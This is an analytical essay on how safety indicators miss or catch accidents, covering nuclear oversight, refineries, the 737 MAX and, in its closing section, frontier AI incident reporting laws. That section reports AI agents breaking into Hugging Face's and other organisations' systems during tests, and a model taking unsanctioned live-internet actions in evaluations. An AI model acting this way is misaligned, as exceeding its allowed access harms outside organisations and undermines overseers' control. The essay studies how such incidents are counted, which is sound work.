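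The older 737s did not have MCAS, so their accident rates could not reflect its risks. Pooling the old and new models would have hidden even a measurable difference between them. If the new model makes 2 per cent of an airline's flights and has twice the usual rate of some accident precursor, the airline's overall rate rises by only 2 per cent. Separating the models would not have helped much, because a new model has too short a record. By the rule of three, 200,000 flights without a crash rule out only crash rates above about 1 in 67,000 flights, and even that rate would be far too high for an airliner. No airline was counting nose-down commands from MCAS, which few pilots knew existed.

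The Indonesian crash had one precursor. The evening before, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew, who regained control by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. Their written report mentioned faulty speed and altitude readings but left out the most alarming symptoms, and the aircraft flew again the next morning. A complete report of that flight would have been more useful than any rate-based indicator.

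The first Boeing 737 MAX crash gave regulators a much stronger signal. In December 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that, without a correction, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had already ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. The second crash came three months after the estimate.

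Regulators then grounded the fleet. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and act only once for each event, and pilots had to train for it in a simulator. Congress also tightened the rules for approving new aircraft. These changes dealt with design and certification, which was appropriate because the fault existed before the first passenger flight.

### Palo Verde and the North Sea: warnings that led to action

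UCS contrasts Davis-Besse with Palo Verde, a three-reactor plant in Arizona. When indicators and inspection findings suggested that the plant was getting worse, its owner blamed isolated events and statistical flukes. The NRC increased its inspections and found more problems, and the plant moved into higher columns of the Action Matrix. The owner eventually replaced the senior managers, and their successors concentrated on improving performance. Between 2000 and 2010 each reactor spent 17 or 18 of 40 quarters outside Column 1, but no serious accident occurred.

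UCS often criticises the NRC, which makes its praise more credible. But Palo Verde is better evidence for inspections than for indicators. In 2007, two inspection findings put one of the plant's reactors in Column 4: a yellow finding for an emergency cooling pipe that the plant had left partly empty of water for years, and a white finding for an unreliable emergency generator. UCS itself says that the indicators, which are almost always green, are not what moves reactors out of Column 1.

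Palo Verde's condition improved after the NRC stepped in with extra inspections, but nobody can know whether the plant would have had an accident without them.

Norway's offshore oil industry is a similar case outside nuclear power. In the early 2000s the safety regulator's annual risk survey showed about 40 sizeable leaks of oil or gas a year. The companies set out to halve the number, and by 2007 it had fallen to about ten, though it rose somewhat afterwards. Leaks that ignite can destroy a platform, so the reduction mattered. As at Palo Verde, no one can identify an accident that the effort prevented.

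### Three different faults

The failures above had three kinds of cause, each with its own remedy.

Sometimes managers know about a hazard but watch an indicator that measures something else. BP knew that refineries could explode and Transocean knew that wells could blow out, yet both companies emphasized injury rates. The remedy is an indicator that tracks the hazard itself, such as a count of releases or of influxes into wells.

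In other cases, the risk model omits the path to the accident, so nobody has chosen an indicator for it. The 737 MAX is the clearest example, and Davis-Besse is a partial one. In the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the agency acknowledges having called this type of damage unforeseen, but it had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, and two plants had found significant corrosion on their lids in 1987. The NRC's methods for estimating risk also covered passive parts such as the vessel less thoroughly than pumps and valves. After the damage at Davis-Besse was found, a task force recommended reviewing this difference, but by 2004 the NRC had postponed the review indefinitely for lack of resources. Adding indicators from the same model cannot correct this kind of omission. People have to investigate events that fit no category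 and learn from events elsewhere, as the NRC did with the cracks at Oconee.

The third fault is failing to act on a signal that somebody has seen. The remedy is to decide in advance who must respond and how. The Action Matrix does this for indicator colours, but no similar rule existed for clogged filters.

| Case | What people relied on | Signal they left out or discounted | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
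| Davis-Besse | Green ratings | Acid deposits, clogged filters, rust, a rise in leakage | Signal not acted on; hazard partly absent from the model |
| Texas City | Falling injury rate | Rising releases, abnormal start-ups, workers' fears | Wrong quantity; signal not acted on |
| Deepwater Horizon | Seven years without a lost-time injury | Earlier influxes, a failed pressure test | Wrong quantity; signal not acted on |
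| 737 MAX | Record of earlier aircraft; assumptions about pilots | The previous evening's flight, then the first crash | Hazard absent from the model; signal acted on too weakly |

Every case in the table includes some failure to act. That may be partly because investigators can nearly always find someone who noticed something wrong before the accident.

### Why these cases cannot give a miss rate

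An indicator's miss rate is the share of accidents that happened without a prior alarm. Calculating it requires data on every accident, including those that followed an alarm. An analyst also needs data on sites that had no accident to judge whether the alarms are worth acting on.

| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm beforehand | Hit: none among these cases, number elsewhere unknown | False alarm or prevented accident: Palo Verde, but nobody knows which |
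| No alarm beforehand | Miss: Texas City, Deepwater Horizon, 737 MAX | Safe or lucky: most sites, with Davis-Besse among the lucky ones |

The three accidents are all misses because they are famous as misses, so they cannot show how often the indicators fail. They fit equally well with a miss rate of 9 per cent (3 in 33), if the same indicators gave warning before 30 other accidents, and a rate of 100 per cent, if they gave warning before none.

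Whether an accident counts as missed or caught also depends on which indicator is used. Texas City was a miss for the injury rate but would have been a catch for the number of releases. An analyst who chooses the indicator after the accident can nearly always find one that gave warning.

For American reactors, UCS's figures fill in the two cells without accidents. UCS calculates that in an average quarter of the first decade, 80 reactors were in Column 1 and 23 were in higher columns. Over 40 quarters, that is about 3,200 reactor-quarters without an alarm and 920 with one. No core damage occurred in either group, so the miss rate is undefined. Including precursors with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage adds one event since 2000, Davis-Besse, which the system missed. A system that missed only one such event in 20 would still have a 5 per cent chance of missing the first, so this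 result rules out very little.

Even a warning followed by an accident would be hard to interpret, because warnings are common. If an accident had struck one of those reactors at random, it would have had a 22 per cent chance of hitting one that was outside Column 1 that quarter. The chance of a coincidence is higher over a longer period. GAO found that 79 of 103 reactors received extra oversight at some point between 2001 and 2005, so a reactor chosen at random had a 77 per cent chance of being one of them.

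Hindsight also distorts the signals. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a lessons-learned paper for the US Department of Energy, suggests that the faulty seals and foam strikes before the two space shuttle disasters were obvious warnings in retrospect, whereas the signs at Davis-Besse were less clearly related to the damage. Staff at a nuclear plant typically write several thousand reports a year about conditions that need attention. If ten other plants with sound lids had cleaned their air coolers as often as Davis-Besse, only one in 11 of the plants that cleaned this often would have had a corroded lid. Those odds might still justify an inspection, but frequent cleaning would be much weaker evidence than it seems to someone who already knows about the corrosion.

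To estimate a miss rate, a regulator would have to define in advance what counts as an alarm, apply that definition to every site, and follow the sites without alarms as carefully as those with them. The NRC's published colour ratings can be tested this way against accident precursors. For airlines and refineries, most of the plant-level or company-level records needed for such a test are confidential.

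## What happens once indicators carry consequences

A nuclear plant that draws extra inspections has to pay for them. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2025), NRC officials think this gives plants a financial reason to perform well. Having to pay also gives plants a reason to report good figures, which they can sometimes do without becoming safer.

### Hesitating operators and extra drills

One example is the industry's fear that operators might hesitate before a manual scram. The NRC's six-month trial of a replacement for the scram rate also covered a second indicator, the number of scrams in which the plant lost its normal means of removing heat. The NRC clarified the second indicator's wording and in 2007 replaced the indicator with the count of complicated scrams.

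The NRC kept the scram rate because the replacement would probably have missed some scrams. That decision leaves open whether the indicator makes operators hesitate to scram a reactor manually. One way to find out would be to track the share of scrams that are automatic. If operators were holding back, more faults would continue until the protection system acted, and that share would rise. The temptation is probably weak at most plants, because the indicator for a reactor that runs 8,000 hours a year turns white only at the fourth scram, so one more scram would change the colour only if the plant had already had three.

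The easiest way to improve the emergency-drill indicator is to practise. Suppose a plant's staff got 107 of 120 required tasks right over two years, a success rate of 89 per cent, so the indicator is white. The plant schedules more drills, and staff get 38 of 40 further tasks right. That brings the total to 145 out of 160, or 91 per cent, and the indicator turns green. The NRC welcomed this extra practice, because no regulation obliges a plant to hold more drills when performance falls.

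The extra drills can also hide a weak crew. If one crew made most of the 13 original mistakes and other crews did the additional drills, the indicator's colour would recover even though the weak crew had not improved. The companion indicator, which tracks how many key staff take part, doesn't reveal this because it doesn't measure how well each person did. The industry had resisted even that indicator, partly because it penalised sites that kept larger emergency teams than the regulations require.

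The commissioners created another useful incentive in January 2026. They stopped counting white findings that a plant identifies itself, so a plant now gains by finding its faults before an inspector does.

### Whether plants under-report

BP paid a bonus at Texas City after the injury rate fell, which gave workers a reason not to report later injuries. Hopkins, however, objected that the rate measured the wrong danger, not that anyone had falsified it. The rise in reported near misses at American mines after a fatal accident suggests that workers may leave many unreported in ordinary years, but it does not show whether pay or penalties are the reason.

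The nuclear evidence is more relevant but still ambiguous. Plants declared fewer safety system functional failures than the Idaho National Laboratory counted, and they had a reason to leave out doubtful cases. But the definition includes conditions that "could have prevented" a safety function, and engineers can disagree in good faith about which conditions qualify.

The NRC's own checks are more reassuring. Since 2000, inspectors verifying plants' figures have recorded very few violations. Most concerned how plants validated and reported data, and very few changed an indicator's colour in a way that moved a plant in the Action Matrix. NRC staff concluded that verification took more time than its safety value justified. In March 2026 the commissioners approved a plan to end the separate verification procedure and move its important parts into other inspections.

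That conclusion doesn't account for deterrence, since the plants knew that someone would check. By the same reasoning, a railway could remove its ticket inspectors because nearly every passenger has a ticket. The Idaho comparison is a better model for detecting under-reporting, because the laboratory had no stake in the result. Repeating it every few years would show whether the gap grows as verification becomes lighter.

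### When the definition changes

An organisation can also improve a figure by changing what counts. Part of the fall in serious refinery events coincided with API's 2016 revision of RP 754, and the inflation adjustment in the August 2026 edition could have a similar effect. If the Tier 1 cost limit for fires and explosions rose from $100,000 to a hypothetical $130,000, a fire that cost $110,000 would move from Tier 1 to Tier 2. The Tier 1 rate would fall and the Tier 2 rate would rise, although nothing had changed at the refinery. American refineries had 77 Tier 1 events in 2025, so moving eight to Tier 2 would look like a 10 per cent improvement.

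Leaving the limit unchanged would also distort the series, because as repairs become more expensive, a fixed limit brings smaller and smaller fires into Tier 1. When a revision breaks the series, the usual remedy is to classify at least one year's events under both editions and publish both totals, so that readers can see how much of the change comes from the rules. Otherwise, any five-year average that spans the revision will mix two definitions.

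The NRC made a larger change on 18 May 2026, when new rules for screening inspection results took effect. Inspectors record a deficiency as a finding only if it is "more than minor", and the agency has raised that threshold. *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (Morgan Lewis, 2026), a law firm's note for plant owners, gives the example of a deficiency in a safety system, which is now minor if the system could still do its job without repairs, workarounds or fresh analysis. NRC staff had told the industry to expect many green findings to become minor, according to *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Rebaselining Public Meeting* (Benney, 2025). Plants must still correct minor deficiencies.

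The NRC had a good reason to rewrite the rules. Its regions had long recorded different numbers of green findings, and the disparity peaked in 2013. In 2015 the agency trained inspectors to apply the old criteria more consistently, but it didn't repeat the training, and the effect wore off as staff left. The new questions should make findings more reliable.

However, they also mean that findings signal problems later. The staff's general principle was that a problem must have some actual impact to be a finding. A mistake that causes a scram qualifies, but one that might make the plant less stable in future is minor. Inspection reports will therefore record fewer of the conditions that come before an event. A similar limit in 2000 kept the signs of leakage at Davis-Besse out of the plant's inspection reports.

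The change also affects another threshold. The NRC raises concerns with a plant when enough of its findings are tagged as involving human performance, or how the plant identifies and fixes problems. If inspectors record fewer findings, fewer plants will reach this threshold, even if their staff make the same mistakes as before. The NRC's staff listed this effect as one of the proposal's drawbacks.

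### Ninety-one of 94 reactors in the best column

GAO found that 91 of the 94 American reactors were in Column 1 of the Action Matrix in June 2025, and the other three were in Column 2. During the first decade of the process, an average of 23 out of 103 reactors were outside Column 1. Nuclear Engineering International reported similar annual results for 2025, with five reactors in Column 2 and none in a worse column.

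The plants may have improved, the measure may no longer distinguish between them, or both. The thresholds reflect performance in the 1990s. If every plant improves on that, almost none will cross them, and a plant's performance can decline a long way before its colour changes.

The scram indicator shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose scrams happen at random and each reactor runs for 8,000 critical hours a year. Four scrams in a year would then turn the indicator white.

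| Average scrams a year | Chance of white or worse in a year |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 57% |

If all reactors halved their average from one scram a year to 0.5, white results would fall by about 90 per cent. The NRC reports that the yearly number of indicators outside green was 86 per cent lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. Halving scrams could produce a drop of about that size, so the 86 per cent figure does not necessarily mean a much greater improvement. The table also shows that the colour now provides little information about a reactor. In a fleet that averages 0.5 scrams a year, a reactor with four times the normal rate would have only a 14 per cent chance of turning white in a given year.

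Other indicators may distinguish between reactors even less. Every result outside green in those last ten years involved a disturbance to the plant's operation, such as a scram, so the indicators for barriers, radiation and emergency preparedness seem to have stayed green at every reactor throughout.

Officials from the NRC and INPO told GAO that a plant's indicators would probably get worse if it skimped on its safety systems. But Davis-Besse's indicators stayed green while its owner put off a modification because of the cost.

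Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by using the numbers behind the colour ratings. If reactors with two scrams in a year later have more precursors than reactors with none, the scram count is still informative but the threshold hides the difference, and the NRC could reveal it by tightening the threshold. That would also increase the temptation to manage the figures, since a second scram would then matter as much as a fourth does now.

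A more direct test would be to pick some all-green plants at random and inspect them far more thoroughly than usual. If inspectors found almost nothing serious, the good ratings would deserve more trust. If they found yellow or red problems at several plants, the ratings would no longer distinguish safer plants from less safe ones. The test would take many inspection hours, which the NRC has decided to reduce.

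### Less inspection instead of better indicators

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to make its oversight more efficient. In May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, directing the agency to revise the Reactor Oversight Process and reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC's staff planned to first design a new set of indicators that covered each cornerstone more fully, and then cut inspections in the areas those indicators covered.

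The NRC staff gave up the first half of this plan, a wholesale revision of the indicators, soon after starting. In meetings, industry representatives pointed out that the NRC could focus its inspections using plant data it already had access to, without creating new indicators. The staff concluded that the revision would not bring the expected benefits, and decided to review indicators one at a time from January 2026. They still went ahead with the cut in inspections. The original plan had relied on better indicators to justify the cut, so the NRC now had to justify it by past performance instead.

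The industry has since asked for fewer indicators. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) sets out NEI's case for abolishing the count of complicated scrams. NEI argues that the ordinary scram rate already includes all these events, that inspectors follow up each one, and that the indicator gives no early warning. It adds that the indicator's definition causes disputes and accounts for four of the eight questions plants have submitted about indicator rules since 2022. According to an NRC meeting summary, NEI also recommended dropping the Mitigating System Performance Index.

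Riti is right that the count of complicated scrams adds no new events, but it does add a lower threshold. Two complicated scrams in a year turn a plant white, whereas it takes about four ordinary ones. In a fleet where hardly anything leaves green, that lower threshold is a reason to keep the count. Abolishing the system index would be more serious, since the scram rate would then be the only indicator that could turn red.

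### The case for a 38 per cent cut

The staff mainly argued that plants perform much better than they did in 2000. The table lists the trends the NRC cited and whether less inspection alone would change each one.

| Measure | Change | Depends on inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| Accident precursors | About 60% fewer a year than in 2000 | Little; most come from plants' event reports |
| Scrams | About half as many a year since 2020 as in the first five years | No |
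| Findings of white or worse | About 70% fewer a year since 2015 than in 2000–2014 | Yes |
| Indicators outside green | 86% fewer a year in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014 | No, though inspectors check the figures |

Closures explain little of this, because the NRC got essentially the same results per reactor. It did not find all the trends equally informative. Scrams rose slightly in the most recent years. Some of the fall in serious findings came from changes to the thresholds for security findings. Much of the rest came from modifications that made plants safer when equipment fails, so the same failure now receives a less severe colour rating. The risk is lower, but maintenance staff may be making as many mistakes as before.

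The staff also reviewed ten years of inspections of how plants find and fix their own problems. These inspections produced 972 findings, 12 of them white. The large team that visited every two years found none of those 12. Other inspectors found them during routine work, especially the resident inspectors based at each plant. This is a good argument for moving hours away from the team visits, and the staff proposed to keep at least two resident inspectors at every site.

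Baseline inspection is the routine programme that every plant receives. The staff's proposal reduced it from 2,018 hours a year at a typical site to 1,245:

| Area | Hours before | Hours proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem-solving, indicator checks and event follow-up | 327 | 165 |

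The commissioners approved the proposal on 25 March 2026 with changes set out in a *Staff Requirements* memorandum. They kept a smaller version of the team visit, once every three years. They also scheduled a 175-hour engineering inspection every three years, rather than every year as the staff had wanted. That averages about 58 hours a year, compared with 280 before the reform.

### The objection that inspection produces the evidence

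The pandemic disrupted NRC inspectors' work in 2020, and green findings fell to their lowest point. They rose again from 2021 to 2024 as inspection recovered. Findings that inspectors had to discover varied much more than those that came to light without inspection, for instance when equipment failed. Plant performance is unlikely to have peaked in 2020 and then declined for four years. The number of findings depends partly on how hard inspectors look, so a fall in findings is a poor reason to reduce inspection.

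Part of the staff's case still holds despite this objection. They recognised that green findings were unreliable and gave more weight to precursors and scrams. Inspectors have little influence on those figures, which are good evidence that the fleet as a whole has improved, even though precursors have shown no clear trend in the last decade.

It is unclear whether the improvement would have happened, or would continue, with less inspection, because the record contains no long period of light inspection for comparison. Between 2000 and 2025 the baseline programme shrank by only about 7 per cent, from 2,165 hours to 2,012. The NRC attributes the improvement to better maintenance and added equipment. Inspectors may have prompted some of that work, just as managers who act on a backlog can prevent the trouble it predicts.

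A fleet average also cannot show which plant is in decline, and the NRC staff noted that the fall in precursors does not measure any single reactor's performance. Finding such a plant is largely the inspectors' job, but the NRC made its deepest cuts to the engineering inspections that look for hidden design faults. No indicator covers these faults, which affected emergency pumps at Davis-Besse. The staff also recommended fewer hours for reviewing corrosion by boric acid, which made the hole in that plant's reactor lid.

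The staff acknowledged most of these dangers. The drawbacks they listed included missing hidden problems without large team inspections and taking longer to notice early signs of declining performance. One of the agency's four regional offices did not concur with the proposal. The NRC has also kept a formal internal objection to the new screening rules confidential.

### The review due in 2028

The NRC plans to assess the new programme by December 2028. The commissioners also want an assessment of all the regulatory changes together, within 24 months of the final rules under the executive order. Those rules are not yet final. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported on 11 September that the NRC had just proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight regulations, so the deadline for this second assessment is unlikely to fall before late 2028.

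Findings will be of little use in either assessment. Inspectors are checking less and, since May 2026, recording less of what they see, so the number of findings should fall whether plants get better or worse. The years before the reform are also a poor baseline because they include the pandemic and the recovery from it. In July 2025, the NRC then told inspectors to complete only the minimum number of checks in each area, and a government shutdown disrupted the last quarter of that year. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) rates the NRC's completion of baseline inspections red for 2025. The NRC attributes the rating to the shutdown and expects it to return to green in 2026.

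The commissioners authorised staff to restore inspections if safety performance declines significantly. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) quotes Chairman Nieh's vote, which called the process "a living program". But staff would first have to detect the decline, mainly from scrams and precursors. By December 2028 the NRC will have about two and a half years of data under the new programme, and it should expect 18 or 19 precursors in that time if the 2015–2024 rate has not changed. If the NRC compares the two periods using the coin-flip method, adjusted for their different lengths, the rate would have to rise by roughly 75 per cent for the NRC to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

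## What is counted about frontier AI in 2026

The NRC can at least judge its reform by counts of precursors and scrams, but the authorities that oversee frontier AI have no comparable series. They have incident reports required by new laws, a handful of incidents that became public in 2026, and tests in which evaluators count how often a model misbehaves. For each, an analyst needs to know what counts as an event, how much activity produced the events, how many went unrecorded and how late they came to light.

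### What American states ask developers to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
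- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in a specified way, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

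Only the deception category can include an event that harms nobody, so it is the only precursor on the list. The other categories are lagging indicators, and the catastrophic category has a very high threshold. At refineries, that threshold might have covered the Texas City explosion, which injured 180 people, but probably none of the Tier 1 events of 2025.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's bill text defines a critical safety incident in the same four parts as California's law. The two states should therefore classify the same event the same way, which makes incidents easier to compare, but New York's definition also has the same gaps.

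One gap became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply, which Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers a mistake. The agents had attacked another company's computers, and the damage was far less than a billion dollars. In API's terms, the law had no tier for a serious release that, by chance, killed no one.

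OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" would bring in failed attempts. But monitoring produces an indicator only if developers must also record and report what they find. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would go further and count any event that weakens a claim in the developer's safety argument.

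### The European definition

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), covers incidents and malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to specified harms. That guidance is about high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and explicitly excludes the reporting duty for general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet that duty by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) or by other means.

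The Code covers much more than the American laws. Its reporting deadlines apply to a single death, serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, serious damage to property or the environment, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. They also apply to serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. The break-in at Hugging Face would therefore probably count as an incident under the Code but not under SB 53.

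The Code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Developers do not have to report near misses separately, which reverses the practice of the older industries. They include data on near misses only in reports on a serious incident, and only if the near misses seem connected to it.

### Deadlines that start at discovery

The table compares the deadlines. New York's are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

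| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first report | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
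| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Later reports | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days | Optional amendments | Optional amendments |

These deadlines do not run from the time of the event, so a developer that takes three months to notice an incident and two days to report it has met all of them except the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. New York's wording is the strictest, because a developer cannot postpone the deadline by delaying its formal decision about what happened. But a developer that does not check its records will not learn the facts that trigger the deadline.

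The Code also lets developers delay the most useful information. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the response, while root cause analysis and any near-miss data can wait for later reports. This order is sensible in an emergency, but an analyst who wants to know which safeguard failed may have to wait until 60 days after the developer has resolved the incident.

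Illinois adopted a similar law on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives a 72-hour deadline for reports to a state agency and the attorney general. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the start of large developers' main duties, including incident reports.

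Unlike California and New York, Illinois will also require independent auditors to examine each large developer's risks and safeguards every year from 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. An audit does not produce a count of events, but an auditor with access to a developer's internal records could compare them with the incidents the developer reported, much as NRC inspectors check plants' figures.

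### No published totals yet

As of mid-November 2026, no regulator appears to have published a count of frontier AI incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, must produce annual summaries from 1 January 2027, and New York's office must do so from a year later. Both states exempt the individual reports from public records requests. California's officials may share them with the legislature and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) reports that those copies may omit what companies call trade secrets.

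The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published its template for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*).

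California's first summary may well list no incidents. By the rule of three, a year without an incident rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above three a year for the whole industry. Even three a year would be alarming, because most of the qualifying events involve death or injury.

The summaries will have other weaknesses as indicators. California's reporting form has fields for the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, but not for how much the model was running. If developers ran their agents ten times as much next year and incidents doubled, safety would appear to have declined, although the number of incidents per hour of operation had fallen by 80 per cent. The set of models covered will also change as more pass the 10²⁶ threshold, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend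 each year whether to redefine a frontier model.

The number of reports may also differ from the number of incidents. The Code lets a developer combine similar incidents in one report if they happen close together. California's summary covers incidents that officials have reviewed since the previous summary, so its contents depend on how fast they review them. An incident that happens and is discovered on 20 December 2026, and is reported on 4 January 2027, the last day allowed, might not appear in a summary until January 2028.

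A federal reporting rule could create another gap. California and New York may both let developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California would not, so California's count could fall simply because companies had begun reporting to the federal government. Adding the totals from different places would overcount incidents, since one incident could appear in the figures for California, New York, Illinois and the EU.

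Developers, like companies in older industries, also have reasons not to report. New York can fine a large developer, defined as one with revenue of more than $500 million, up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one. These fines are small for a company of that size. The Commission has tried to make reporting less risky for developers. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, published by act legal, notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

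California's officials could fix some of these problems without a new law, for instance by requesting voluntary reports of the amount of activity. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. If other states copy California's form, their forms will also omit the amount of activity, the denominator needed to calculate rates.

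### The incidents of 2026 as data points

Most of what outsiders know comes from disclosures that no regulator compiled. It emerged in 2026 that agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had reached outside systems in several incidents. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, and Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had got into three organisations' systems during tests.

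Even the number of events is uncertain. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases could count as two disclosures, four affected organisations, or more than 700 agents that misbehaved. The number of organisations describes the harm, while the number of agents better indicates how widespread the behaviour was. But agents that exchange messages do not act independently, so 700 agents in one attack are much weaker evidence about the model than 700 separate runs would be. API's worked examples settle such counting questions for refineries.

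The delays vary a great deal:

- OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).
- Anthropic disclosed its three cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the tests dated back to April, so the earliest had taken place three to four months before.
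- In a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the government heard about the event 84 days after it happened.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. A reporting system that relies only on developers would have been slower, and might have missed the attack altogether if Hugging Face had not noticed it.

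A gap of 84 days also does not show that anyone would have broken a rule like California's, which gives developers 15 days to report an event after discovering it. A developer that took 69 days to discover the event would still have been on time. To tell slow detection from slow reporting, an analyst needs to know when the event happened, when the developer discovered it and when the developer told someone. California's form requires only the first of these dates, though the office can see when a report arrives.

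Delay also makes the latest months look safer than they were. If every incident took 84 days to come to light, a count published on 1 October would include nothing that happened after 9 July. This would be an inconvenience for a refinery, but it is a bigger problem for a developer that replaces its models within months, because much of a model's record may become visible only shortly before a successor replaces it.

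The cluster of disclosures in the summer could mean that agents had become more dangerous, that companies were running far more of them, or that one publicised case had led other companies to search their records. The rise in reported near misses at American mines after a fatal accident was ambiguous in the same way. The disclosures also do not allow a ranking of developers, because a company that examines every test run and publishes what it finds will have a worse record than one that does not look. Comparing companies would require knowing how many similar runs each had carried out and having some idea of how thoroughly each had checked them.

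The incidents are still informative without a rate, as Hopkins thought the abnormally low temperature at Longford was. They show that a model under test can reach other people's computers, and that the barriers meant to prevent this have failed more than once.

### What evaluators count

Evaluators can calculate a rate because they decide how many times to run a model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that a model took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. This rate of 8 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4.5 to 14 per cent.

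The interval is wide because there were few events. The formula used earlier for emergency drills gives a standard deviation of √(0.082 × 0.918 ÷ 122), or about 2.5 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard deviations produces a range from 3.3 to 13 per cent. A method better suited to small counts moves the range up slightly, to the published figures. Both methods assume the runs are independent. If most of the ten actions came from one or two unusual tasks, the true uncertainty would be larger.

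A test of this size can show that a behaviour is not a freak occurrence, but it is too small to track progress well. If the developer released a new model that behaved this way half as often, an evaluator using the coin-flip method would need about 36 events from the old model to detect the improvement reliably. At a rate of 8 per cent, that means about 440 runs of each model. Even if the new model took no such actions in 122 runs, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5 per cent.

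An evaluator can get more data by paying for more runs, whereas a refinery would have to wait decades for that many serious leaks. Repeating the same tasks with each new model also gives a consistent series, which companies' own disclosures cannot provide.

### Why 8 per cent is not a deployment rate

The institute measured this rate with the model's safeguards switched off. This is a reasonable way to study the model's own tendencies, but ordinary customers use the model with safeguards on. Evaluators also choose tasks that are likely to cause trouble, because they would learn little from tasks that never do, but most customers don't request such tasks.

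A rough conversion for this one kind of task would be:

rate in use = rate in the test × share of sessions that resemble the test × share of attempts that safeguards fail to stop

If one session in 1,000 resembled the test and the safeguards stopped 95 per cent of attempts, the rate in use would be 0.082 × 0.001 × 0.05, or about 4 in a million. If the safeguards stopped half of the attempts, it would be 41 in a million. Both assumptions are invented, and they affect the answer far more than whether the true test rate is 4.5 or 14 per cent.

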